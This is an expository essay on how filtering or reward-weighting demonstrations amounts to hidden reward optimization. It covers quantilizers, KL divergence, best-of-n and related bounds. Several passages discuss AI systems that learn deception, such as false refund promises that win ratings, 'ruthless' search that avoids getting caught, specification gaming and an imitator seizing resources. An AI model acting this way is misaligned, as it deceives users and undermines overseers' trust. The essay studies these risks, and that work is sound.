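# Outcome-filtered and reward-weighted imitation: how much optimization is hidden in selecting demonstrations

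## What does it mean to imitate only the demonstrations that turned out well?

In imitation learning, the developer gives a machine examples of people doing a task instead of a goal, and the machine learns to imitate them. Often the developer first selects only the attempts that ended well. This selection rule, an outcome filter, uses a measured result to decide what the system will imitate, so the method falls somewhere between imitation and the pursuit of a high score.

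Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded chats in which 50 clerks each handled 20 customer complaints. The clerks vary in speed and skill. A few have discovered that customers leave happy if they are told a refund is coming, whether or not one is. Customers rate each chat from 0 to 10 as it closes, days before a refund would arrive.

The clerks are the demonstrators, and each chat is a trajectory, meaning one complete attempt at the task, including every situation and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a clerk's habits and a trained model both count as policies. The base distribution is the distribution of behavior in the chats before anyone selects among them by outcome. The customer's rating is the score. A false promise of a refund is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the score does not reflect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 chats contain such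 a promise.

The company can now use its records in at least three ways. First, it can clone all the chats. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the clerk's next message from the conversation so far, with no reward signal. A perfect clone that could see the whole conversation would act in each chat like a clerk drawn at random from the fifty, not like an average of them, and about 2 percent of its chats would contain a false promise. Second, the company can clone only the 100 best-rated chats, a keep fraction q of 0.1. Third, it can train on all the chats but give the better ones more weight, which is called reward-weighted imitation. A common weight is exp(score/β), where a smaller β selects more strongly.

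One formula covers all three. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the training loss for behavior cloning as a sum over recorded actions, where each term is the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, multiplied by a weight w. Setting w = 1 everywhere gives plain cloning. Setting w = 1 for attempts at or above some threshold and w = 0 for the rest gives cloning of the top tenth, or whatever fraction meets the threshold. Exponential weights can also be used for w. If the 100 best chats are those rated 9 or 10, the weights are as follows.

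| What the company does | Chat rated 5 | Chat rated 8 | Chat rated 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights by exp(score/2), relative to a chat rated 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.2 |

Weighting examples in the loss has the same effect as sampling each one with probability proportional to its weight. Weighting the loss is therefore equivalent to changing the dataset, and filtering is the special case in which some of the weights are zero.

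In offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed record of past behavior and rewards, the top-fraction recipe has served both as an analysis tool and as a proposed method. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a model that predicts actions from a target return, and used "percentile behavior cloning" to investigate what that model was doing. This meant cloning the top 10, 25, 40 or 100 percent of time steps, ranked by the return of the episode they came from. The paper did not consider this a realistic method, because a developer can find the best percentage only by running the resulting policies and comparing them, which is another selection by outcome. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proposed nearly the same thing as a method in its own right, called Filtered Behavior Cloning. It keeps the successes if the task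 simply succeeds or fails, and otherwise keeps the top x percent of attempts by final return.

### The quantilizer

Theorists had reached the same construction by starting with a maximizer and asking how to make it less dangerous. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* announcement motivates it with a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and does so without regard to whether it crashes the market. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, ranks them by expected score, and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution could be the actions people take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each.

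*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine, even if nobody has inspected the apples. A picker who searches the heap for the most extreme apple by some measure may end up choosing only among bad ones. The same passage raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from, which matters for the fifty clerks because some of them lie.

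Ryan Carey connected the idea to recorded demonstrations. In the version that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes, the agent orders the demonstrations by the score they attained and imitates only those in the top q. His formal definition has three cases. Write D(a) for the probability of an action a in the demonstrations. The quantilizer then takes a

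- with probability D(a)/q, if a lies above the cutoff;
- with whatever probability is still left over, if a sits exactly at the cutoff;
- never, if a lies below it.

In the company's records, each chat has a base probability of 1/1,000. With q = 0.1, each of the 100 best chats has a probability of 1/100 and the other 900 have a probability of zero. At q = 1, the quantilizer is a pure imitator. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the best-scoring action in the demonstrations. In between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and Taylor used this to derive a limit on the expected hidden cost.

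Carey also defines true performance as the sum of an explicit reward U, which the score captures, and an implicit reward I, which the designer never wrote down. Here the rating is U, and a false promise makes I negative. In one of his test tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper is supposed to travel forward and stay up, but the demonstrations are ranked only by how far it leans forward.

Cloning the top tenth only approximates a quantilizer. Carey names two sources of error: the developer has only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the filtered data. Filtering also ranks attempts by the score they happened to get, whereas Taylor's definition ranks actions by their expected score, so a clerk who drew an easy customer moves up in the filter's ranking but not in Taylor's.

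*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes another construction, which trains a generative model on human actions, samples from it several times and returns the highest-ranked sample. A commenter there points out that if the training data already have reward labels, the problem becomes trivial, because one can condition the model on a reward in the top 5 percent. The version built from demonstrations seems more practical than LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry suggests when it calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey trained his on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, and in two of his three tasks he used a network with two 20-unit layers.

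### How far a policy has moved

The density ratio is one of two measures of the gap between a selected policy and the base distribution. It is the probability of a behavior under the selected policy divided by its probability under the base. Suppose 12 of the 100 best-rated chats contain a false promise, because such promises please customers. A clone that reproduced those chats exactly would make false promises in 12 percent of its conversations, compared with 2 percent for a clone of all the chats. The density ratio for false promises is 12/2, or 6.

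KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it) condenses all the density ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over what the new policy does:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · log( new(x) / base(x) )

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the top tenth, every chat the new policy can produce is exactly ten times as likely as before, so the average log ratio is log 10, which is 3.32 bits or 2.30 nats.

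KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one output has become much more likely. Suppose a policy follows the base distribution 95 percent of the time and otherwise replays one particular chat. That chat becomes about 51 times more likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.22 bits. Keeping only the top tenth gives a KL divergence 15 times as large, although it makes no chat more than 10 times as likely. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that every bad behavior has stayed rare.

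KL divergence matters in practice because developers already use it to keep a system close to a policy they trust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize reward, can drift toward unwanted behavior, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty on KL divergence from the trusted policy as the common countermeasure. According to the paper, every leading language model of the time was a reinforcement learner with such a penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base model.

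### Why pure imitation might be safe

The case for imitation comes in two forms that writers often confuse. The first is about frequency. An imitator does things about as often as people do, so it almost never does things that people almost never do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to existential risk. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator probably imitates well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

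A clone that makes one odd move may land in a conversation unlike any in its training data, where it may no longer choose each action about as often as the clerks would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses this with an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model of a clerk gives 0.5 to offering a voucher and 0.5 to calling a supervisor, and another gives 0.3 and 0.7, the imitator offers a voucher with probability 0.3 and calls the supervisor with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it hands the decision to the clerk.

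They proved that this imitator's requests for help become rare over time, and that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. In a toy simulation, a travel agency's imitator chose restaurant features for three clients who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, countable class of candidates and that the imitator can always ask for help, which ordinary behavior cloning cannot do.

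Even if the frequency argument is entirely correct, it implies only that the clone will match the demonstrators. The clone trained on all 1,000 chats still makes false promises 2 percent of the time, or 20,000 times in a million complaints.

The other form of the case concerns how the system arrives at its actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the only practical ways for an AI to accomplish impressive things are to search for actions that achieve its goals or to predict what a skilled human would do and then do that. He argues that searching is ruthless by default, in that a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. A system that searched for high ratings would find that falsely promising a refund works, because customers give their ratings before they learn the truth. A clone trained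 on all the chats occasionally makes the same promise, but only because some clerks did, and not because its training favored the promise for the rating it earned.

The clerks chose their words for effect, and a good clone reproduces any scheming in the records. So the claim is only that neither the developer nor the training algorithm picked any of the system's actions for their measured consequences.

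Both forms have critics. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator would itself cause human extinction. According to one of the two arguments they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting very well requires deciding where to direct attention, those decisions serve the goal of predicting well, and a part of the system with that goal would try to seize resources for it. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation it runs in, so its simplest model of its own influence would cover only that computation. Their answer depends on which model is simpler, and no experiment backs it. Byrnes concedes in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026) that it is a bit misleading to say models follow "the human distribution of outputs". Language models may behave differently from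 people in unfamiliar situations, and people did not write all of the models' training text.

A filter can weaken one of the two arguments without weakening the other. If the company dropped every chat recorded on a Monday, the clone's habits might differ slightly from those of the full staff, but not because of the ratings. If it kept only the 100 best-rated chats, the rating would decide what the clone learns, and this kind of selection is mathematically close to maximizing the rating with a penalty for leaving the base distribution. An outcome filter might weaken the safety case's frequency argument by an amount one can calculate from q. It is less clear whether the filter cancels the other argument entirely or only in proportion to how hard it selects.

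## Why is imitating the best outcomes a form of reward maximization?

Two mathematical results connect selecting demonstrations with maximizing reward. First, training on demonstrations in proportion to their scores raises a lower bound on the expected score. Second, weighting demonstrations exponentially by score has exactly the same target policy as maximizing reward with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution.

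### A lower bound on the expected score

Write x for a trajectory, S(x) for its score, base(x) for its probability under the base distribution and new(x) for its probability under the policy in training. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected score, J:

J = Σ new(x) · S(x)

The company cannot read J off its records, because the clerks produced those records and the new policy did not. The usual remedy is to multiply and divide by base(x). The sum then runs over the clerks' behavior, and each chat carries its density ratio as a correction, which statisticians call an importance weight:

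J = Σ base(x) · [ new(x) / base(x) ] · S(x)

This step assumes that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base. The next step uses an elementary fact about logarithms: u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. If no score is negative, putting the density ratio in place of u gives

J ≥ Σ base(x) · S(x) · [ 1 + log( new(x) / base(x) ) ]

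The new policy appears in only one term on the right, so the right side is the same as

Σ base(x) · S(x) · log new(x) + a constant

The probability of a whole chat is the product of the probabilities of the clerk's choices and the customer's replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the customer's replies can be dropped because they do not depend on the policy. This leaves the log-probability of each recorded action, multiplied by the score of the chat it came from. Maximizing the sum of these terms is behavior cloning weighted by score.

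The condition on negative scores matters in practice because a negative weight on a failed attempt rewards the model for making that attempt ever less likely. Log-probability has no lower bound, so the objective can grow without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that deleting these attempts keeps the objective bounded above.

The bound also provides a guarantee of improvement. When the new policy equals the base, every density ratio is 1 and the two sides are equal, so any change that raises the right side from there must raise the true expected score by at least as much. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar guarantee for a learning procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They related it to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between weighting data and refitting a model,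 and showed when the procedure is certain to increase the mean return, even if it changes the parameters a lot. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the approach for robots, which can break when trying out random policies, and named it reward-weighted regression.

If the clone fits the score-weighted data perfectly and the policy controls the whole outcome, the average score rises by the variance of the scores divided by their original average. For example, if chat ratings had an average of 6 and a variance of 4, the average would rise to about 6.67. If every chat had the same rating, the variance would be zero and weighting would change nothing.

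With a pass/fail score, the failures drop out of the sum, leaving ordinary cloning of the attempts that passed. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) makes this point about language models, whose developers call cloning supervised fine-tuning. A developer who trains only on correct solutions has in effect written a reward function, even if nobody thinks of it as one. The same argument covers graded quality. If the company sets several thresholds and includes a chat in the dataset once for each threshold it clears, cloning that dataset also maximizes a lower bound on an expected score.

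The bound is weak, though. Suppose a chat passes if it is among the 100 best-rated and, for simplicity, that the policy also controls the customer's replies. The clerks pass 10 percent of the time. A perfect clone of the kept chats passes every time, but the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 0.1 × (1 + log 10), or 33 percent. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the pass/fail bound with its constant, the base policy's pass rate, and note that the bound loosens as the new policy diverges from the base. A developer who maximizes the bound is therefore pushing the expected score up, but the actual score may be well above the bound.

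### The exact identity

The other result starts from a different objective. Instead of the expected score alone, let the policy maximize the expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the base:

expected score − β · KL(new ‖ base)

Define a target policy by multiplying each base probability by exp(S(x)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

target(x) = base(x) · exp( S(x)/β ) / Z

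Substituting this definition into the objective and collecting the logarithms turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(new ‖ target)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore the target itself, with no approximation anywhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior*, use this formula for offline reinforcement learning and credit it to earlier work. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

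If the company weights its chats by exp(score/2), a perfect clone of the weighted data has exactly the policy that a reinforcement learner would reach by maximizing the rating with a KL penalty of β = 2. The value of β determines how much a higher rating can offset a behavior's rarity among the clerks. At β = 2, one extra rating point makes up for a behavior being about 1.65 times rarer. The formula penalizes a false promise only for being rare, not for being false.

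### Which problem each selection rule solves

The other rules fit into the same framework, sometimes with a different score or a different kind of limit.

| Rule | Policy it aims at, before rescaling | Problem that policy solves |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | base × exp(score/β) | Highest expected score minus β × KL from the base |
| Linear weighting | base × score | Highest expected log(score) minus KL from the base |
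| Keeping every pass | base, restricted to passes | Smallest KL from the base among policies that always pass |
| Quantilizer with fraction q | base/q above the cutoff | Highest expected score with no density ratio above 1/q |

Linear weighting is exponential weighting with log(score) as the reward and β = 1, because any positive score equals exp(log(score)). Doubling every score leaves the relative weights unchanged, but moving the zero point can change them a lot. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chat rated 10 counts twice as much as one rated 5. If the company had used a scale from 10 to 20, the same chats would be rated 20 and 15, and the better one would count only 1.33 times as much. When the ratings themselves are the reward in exponential weighting, adding 10 to every rating leaves the relative weights unchanged, while doubling the ratings shifts more of the weight to the highest-rated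 chats.

For the hard filter, let q be the base pass rate. Any policy that produces only passing attempts satisfies

KL(new ‖ base) = log(1/q) + KL(new ‖ base among passes)

The first term is the same for every policy that never fails. The second is zero only if the policy reproduces the passing attempts in their original proportions, as the filter does. A policy that always replayed one of the company's 100 best chats would pass just as often, but its KL divergence would be 6.9 nats instead of 2.3. So when the policy controls the outcome, a hard filter fully maximizes the pass rate and, among the policies that do so, gives the one closest to the demonstrators. How mild the optimization is depends entirely on the share of attempts that pass.

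The quantilizer replaces the KL penalty with a cap of 1/q on the density ratio, and the goal is to maximize the expected score within that cap. If an action is below its cap while a worse-scoring action still has some probability, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises the expected score. The optimal policy therefore puts every action above some cutoff score at its cap and gives every action below the cutoff probability zero, as in Carey's three-case definition.

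The top tenth of the company's chats is the solution to two optimization problems, one about KL divergence and one about density ratios, but not to the one that exponential weighting solves. At the same KL divergence, exponential weighting reaches an expected rating at least as high, because it also gives a 10 more weight than a 9. However, it has no built-in cap of 1/q on the factor by which any one behavior's probability can grow.

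### Three ways to ask a model for a high score

A developer can also leave the dataset unfiltered and select for high reward when the system acts, as the AI safety researcher Sam Marks discusses in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The developer trains a generative model, which learns to produce samples resembling its training data, on people's attempts at a task and the rewards they received. The developer then samples an attempt from the model conditional on a high reward. Marks lists three ways to do this.

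- Fix a reward that would be good enough, such as 100, and condition on it. If the target stays put while the agent improves, the agent resembles a satisficer, which settles for an acceptable result.
- Take a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and condition on that. Marks calls this an implementation of a quantilizer and likes it best.
- Sample from the model with a bias toward high reward, for instance in proportion to exp(reward).

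Marks trusts the exponential bias least. It would be very likely to choose an action with a very high reward even if that action is unlikely in the training data, and he writes that the approach "feels much more like an optimizer". His appendix proves the identity above, so his concern also applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and he expects the two to overfit a flawed reward model in similar ways. He proposes experiments to check this but reports none. He describes the reasoning in the post's safety section as somewhere between argument sketches and an attempt to justify an intuition.

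Marks's ranking seems right about the worst case, where scores have no upper limit, but it does not hold at every setting. If an action has a base probability of one in a million and scores 20β above everything else, its weight is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times that of the others, and the exponentially weighted policy takes it 99.8 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 takes it at most 20 times in a million. The contrast is much smaller with ratings that stop at 10. At β = 2, no chat can then count more than about 148 times as much as another. A large β can also make exponential weighting gentler than a narrow percentile.

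Conditioning on a fixed reward can optimize more strongly than the word "satisficer" suggests. Conditioning on a reward of 100 divides the probability of every attempt that earned 100 by the frequency of that reward. If one demonstration in 10,000 earned it, the density ratio is 10,000. If none did, the model has to extrapolate, and the base distribution no longer constrains the result in any calculable way.

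### Where filtered cloning and reinforcement learning part ways

Both results are about the policy that training aims at. Neither implies that the trained network searches for high scores when it acts, so they don't settle the argument about how an imitator produces its actions. Imitating the best outcomes also still differs from reinforcement learning in several practical ways.

One pass of filtering is a single step of improvement. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left one succeeds half the time, the right one always succeeds, and the demonstrator pulls each equally often. Filtering for success leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so the clone pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of its attempts. That beats the demonstrator's 3/4, but a reinforcement learner would end up pulling right every time. Because the left lever's outcome is random,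 the hard filter here has the same effect as weighting each pull linearly by its lever's chance of success. Filtering the clone's own attempts and training again would raise the ratio of right to left pulls to four to one, and later rounds would raise it further.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* links the slow progress of filtered cloning to its lack of negative examples, which gives the policy an incentive to stay near the base until someone draws new samples. *Agent Q* (2024) identifies the length of training as another limit. Because filtered fine-tuning has no explicit divergence penalty, only a cap on the number of training rounds keeps the model near its starting point. More recent practice treats filtered cloning as a first stage. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, clones verified attempts and restarts every round from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift.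 It then adds reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of success as the reward, to get past a plateau.

Qin and Springenberg also try to close the gap without collecting new data. They further weight each kept attempt by the density ratio between a slightly outdated copy of the model and the base model. As that copy approaches the current model, the lower bound approaches the true expected score. In the lever example, each refresh of the copy works like another round of filtering, until the model always pulls right. They warn that the policy collapses onto one action, which in this case happens to be the correct one. In larger problems, they clip or smooth the weights.

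They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter language model, using 1,000 worked solutions that other researchers had selected from 59,000 candidates for quality and diversity. The results below are percentages of correct answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH 500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

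| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Cloning the selected solutions | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| The same, with importance weights | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems, and chance could account for much of it. Most of the improvement came from simply cloning the selected solutions. The authors also had no access to the model that wrote the solutions, so they measured the density ratios against the model they started from, which made that model the anchor instead of the demonstrator.

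In simulated robot control, the benefit depended on the data. On mixed-quality recordings of a walking robot, cloning the best tenth scored 58.8. Counting the better attempts more often raised this to 66.2, and importance weights raised it to 75.8. The best conventional offline method tested scored 81.8. On recordings of an expert walker, all three cloning variants scored about 109.

Tightening the bound can let the model move further from the base model, as Zhu and colleagues show for a related method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning. It weights each demonstration by the probability the model already gives it, so likely demonstrations gain further weight and the effective dataset shrinks. After training on 10,000 medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2 percent on three medical tests, down from 31.4 percent before training. When they added a KL penalty for moving away from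 the starting model, the average rose to 42.0 percent. On mathematics, with a different base model, the method did nearly as well without the penalty (27.8) as with it (28.8). The weights come from the model's own probabilities rather than a score, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about outcome filters. It suggests that the looseness of the ordinary bound partly served as a penalty, keeping the model closer to its starting point.

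Weighted cloning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same optimum if the network can represent the target exactly. If it can't, the two methods can approximate the target differently, which Chen and colleagues describe through the two directions of KL divergence. Weighted cloning minimizes KL(target ‖ new), which penalizes a policy for leaving out anything the target does, so the policy spreads out to cover everything. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(new ‖ target), which penalizes a policy for doing things the target rarely does, so the policy may concentrate on one part of the target.

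Suppose the clerks in the best chats offered either 10 or 50 dollars in store credit. With a simple model that can represent only one cluster of amounts, weighted cloning would center on about 30 dollars, which no clerk offered, while reinforcement learning would settle near 10 or near 50. Either error could matter for safety, because covering both amounts can produce behavior outside the demonstrations, and concentrating on one can make that behavior far more common than it was. A modern language model can represent several clusters, so its covering error is probably smaller than in Chen and colleagues' illustrations, which use simple bell-shaped policies.

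Why should reinforcement learning add anything if a developer can clone weighted data instead? In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) study this question for preference data, in which people mark the better of two outputs, rather than for filtered demonstrations. They compare an offline method, which fits the policy directly to the recorded preferences, with an online method, which first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on its own fresh outputs as ranked by that model. They prove that the two methods produce equally good policies if optimization is perfect and the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions.

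In their experiments, the online method still did better. They trained language models to summarize posts and used GPT-4o to compare the results with summaries written by people. Both methods used the same loss function, human preferences and starting model. With 1.4 billion parameters, the offline model won 49.7 percent of its comparisons and the online model won 56.1 percent. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9 and 60.8 percent.

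Only one of the six explanations survived testing. For many tasks, judging an output is simpler than producing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than producing. The advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, where the win rates were 21.9 and 23.2 percent. It disappeared when summaries were scored by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, since judging them would require knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

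Customer service is probably like the ordinary summaries, since it is easier to tell whether a customer is pleased than to please one. If the result carries over from preferences to ratings, a reinforcement learner trained on the company's 1,000 chats would earn higher ratings than a model trained to imitate the best hundred, but its objective would still contain no term for false promises.

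## How much optimization does each filtering rule apply?

The keep fraction q, the number of samples n and the exponential setting β are on different scales, so their values alone don't tell a developer which rule selects harder. KL divergence from the base distribution puts them on one scale, and a single formula gives it for any rule that reweights the base. If an attempt x has weight w(x), and W is the average weight under the base, then x becomes w(x)/W times as likely, and

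KL(new ‖ base) = [ average of log w(x) under the new policy ] − log W

For a filter that keeps the top fraction q, every kept attempt has weight 1 and W equals q, so the formula gives log(1/q), as in the previous section. Keeping the top half applies one bit of optimization, and each further halving adds one more. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the same value for sampling from a model until a result clears a threshold.

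With exponential weights, log w(x) is S(x)/β, so the KL divergence is the average score after weighting divided by β, minus log Z. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this form. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponential weighting shifts the distribution up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats. For ratings with a standard deviation of 2 points, weighting by exp(score/2) would give a KL divergence of 0.72 bits and raise the average by 2 points. The real gain would be smaller because ratings are capped at 10.

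With linear weights, the KL divergence is the average of log S(x) after reweighting minus the log of the average score before reweighting. It is at most log(1 + variance/average²), where the variance and average are those of the scores before reweighting. For chat ratings with an average of 6 and a variance of 4, this upper bound is 0.15 bits, the same as the KL divergence for a filter that drops only the worst tenth.

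### Best-of-n and weighting by rank

Best-of-n means drawing n attempts from the base and keeping the one with the highest score. To find its KL divergence, replace each score with its percentile rank u, the share of base attempts that score lower. Under the base, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density ratio at rank u:

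new(u) / base(u) = n · uⁿ⁻¹

This ratio reaches its maximum, n, at the very top rank. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The subtracted term is there because the winner usually ranks somewhat below the very top.

For n = 2 the density ratio is 2u. Weighting every attempt by its percentile rank gives the same ratio, because the average rank is one half. A company that weighted each chat by its rank would therefore be training toward the same policy as one that repeatedly drew two chats and kept the better one. Both methods apply log 2 − 1/2 nats of optimization, which is about 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. This amount does not depend on where the rating scale starts, whereas the amount applied by weighting linearly by the rating does.

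Best-of-n can also exactly match exponential weighting. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for a single output with no tied scores, this happens only if the score is a constant plus a multiple of log u. Such scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. With other scores, best-of-n can still come close. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution stays within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence.

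Many papers used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output's probability starts at 1/2 and can at most double, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit. The formula gives 2.02 bits for n = 10 and 5.22 bits for n = 100, and grows without limit as n increases.

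The formula is inaccurate when the n samples are likely to include the same output, or the same top score, more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For ten long answers, each with a probability below one in 100,000, the error is under 0.002 nats. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", which the model nearly always answers the same way, they found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to outputs that share a score, such as chats rated 10. He also shows that the formula is exact if scores are continuous and no two outputs share one.

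Pass/fail scores are an extreme case of ties. If 10 percent of attempts pass, best-of-n can't apply more than 3.32 bits of optimization, because as n grows it approaches a filter that keeps every passing attempt and rejects the rest. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 therefore changes almost nothing, even though the formula's value rises from 5.22 to 8.52 bits.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a softened best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. The experiment kept the base policy, the range of rewards and the sampling settings fixed, and changed only which outputs received high rewards. This changed the KL divergence but not an earlier bound based on the range of rewards. A developer therefore needs the scores as well as n to find the actual number of bits.

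### The rules compared

How much a rule raises the average score also depends on the distribution of scores. The table assumes a normal distribution, a policy that controls its score and a clone that fits the selected data perfectly. Breeders use the same calculation when choosing which plants or animals to breed, and they call the gain in standard deviations the selection intensity. Excellence in Breeding, a crop-breeding platform, calculates it as the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share kept. The *Appendix* on Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, lists 1.755 for the top 10 percent and 2.665 for the top 1 percent. For a filter that keeps more than half, the appendix multiplies the value for the discarded share by the ratio of discarded to kept. Dropping the worst tenth therefore raises the average by 1.755 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.195 standard deviations.

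| Rule | Bits | Largest density ratio | Gain (standard deviations) | Most that any policy could gain with those bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst 10% | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.195 | 0.459 |
| Weight by rank, or best-of-2 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.564 | 0.622 |
| Keep the top half | 1.00 | 2 | 0.798 | 1.177 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.02 | 10 | 1.539 | 1.675 |
| Best-of-26 | 3.31 | 26 | 1.982 | 2.143 |
| Keep the top 10% | 3.32 | 10 | 1.755 | 2.146 |
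| Exponential weighting, β = 0.47σ | 3.32 | no cap | 2.146 | 2.146 |
| Keep the top 1% | 6.64 | 100 | 2.665 | 3.035 |

The last column comes from a limit that Mroueh proves for any policy. If the base scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average score can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL), with KL in nats. Doubling this limit takes four times the KL divergence. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit. Larger gains are possible if the base distribution has heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme scores.

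The mildest filter in the table, which drops the worst tenth, uses its bits least efficiently. It achieves less than half of the maximum gain possible with 0.15 bits, while keeping the top 1 percent achieves 88 percent of the maximum for its bits.

Real clones may not achieve the gains in the table, because a filter also shrinks the dataset. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) trained a robot arm to pick up and place objects. Cloning the best half of the recorded attempts (304) gave an average score of 0.723, compared with 0.818 for cloning all of them. Scores varied enough between runs that the difference could be noise, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that one bit of selection should bring.

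### Why exponential weighting gains the most per bit

The identity in the previous section implies that only the exponentially weighted policy maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the same result. Exponential weighting therefore reaches the highest expected score for any given number of bits of KL divergence, because another policy with the same divergence and an equal or higher score would also maximize that objective.

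The top-tenth filter is inefficient in two ways. First, it makes every kept chat ten times as likely, whether the chat barely made the cutoff or was the best of all. Moving a little probability from the worst kept chat to the best would raise the average score and leave the KL divergence almost unchanged, because the two density ratios start out equal. Second, the filter removes the other 900 chats completely. Relative to the probability moved, removing the last trace of a chat adds far more to the KL divergence than removing the first half of it. Giving a little probability back to a chat just below the cutoff would therefore reduce the KL divergence while barely lowering the average score. Exponential weighting avoids both inefficiencies by raising the log of the density ratio by the same amount for each extra point.

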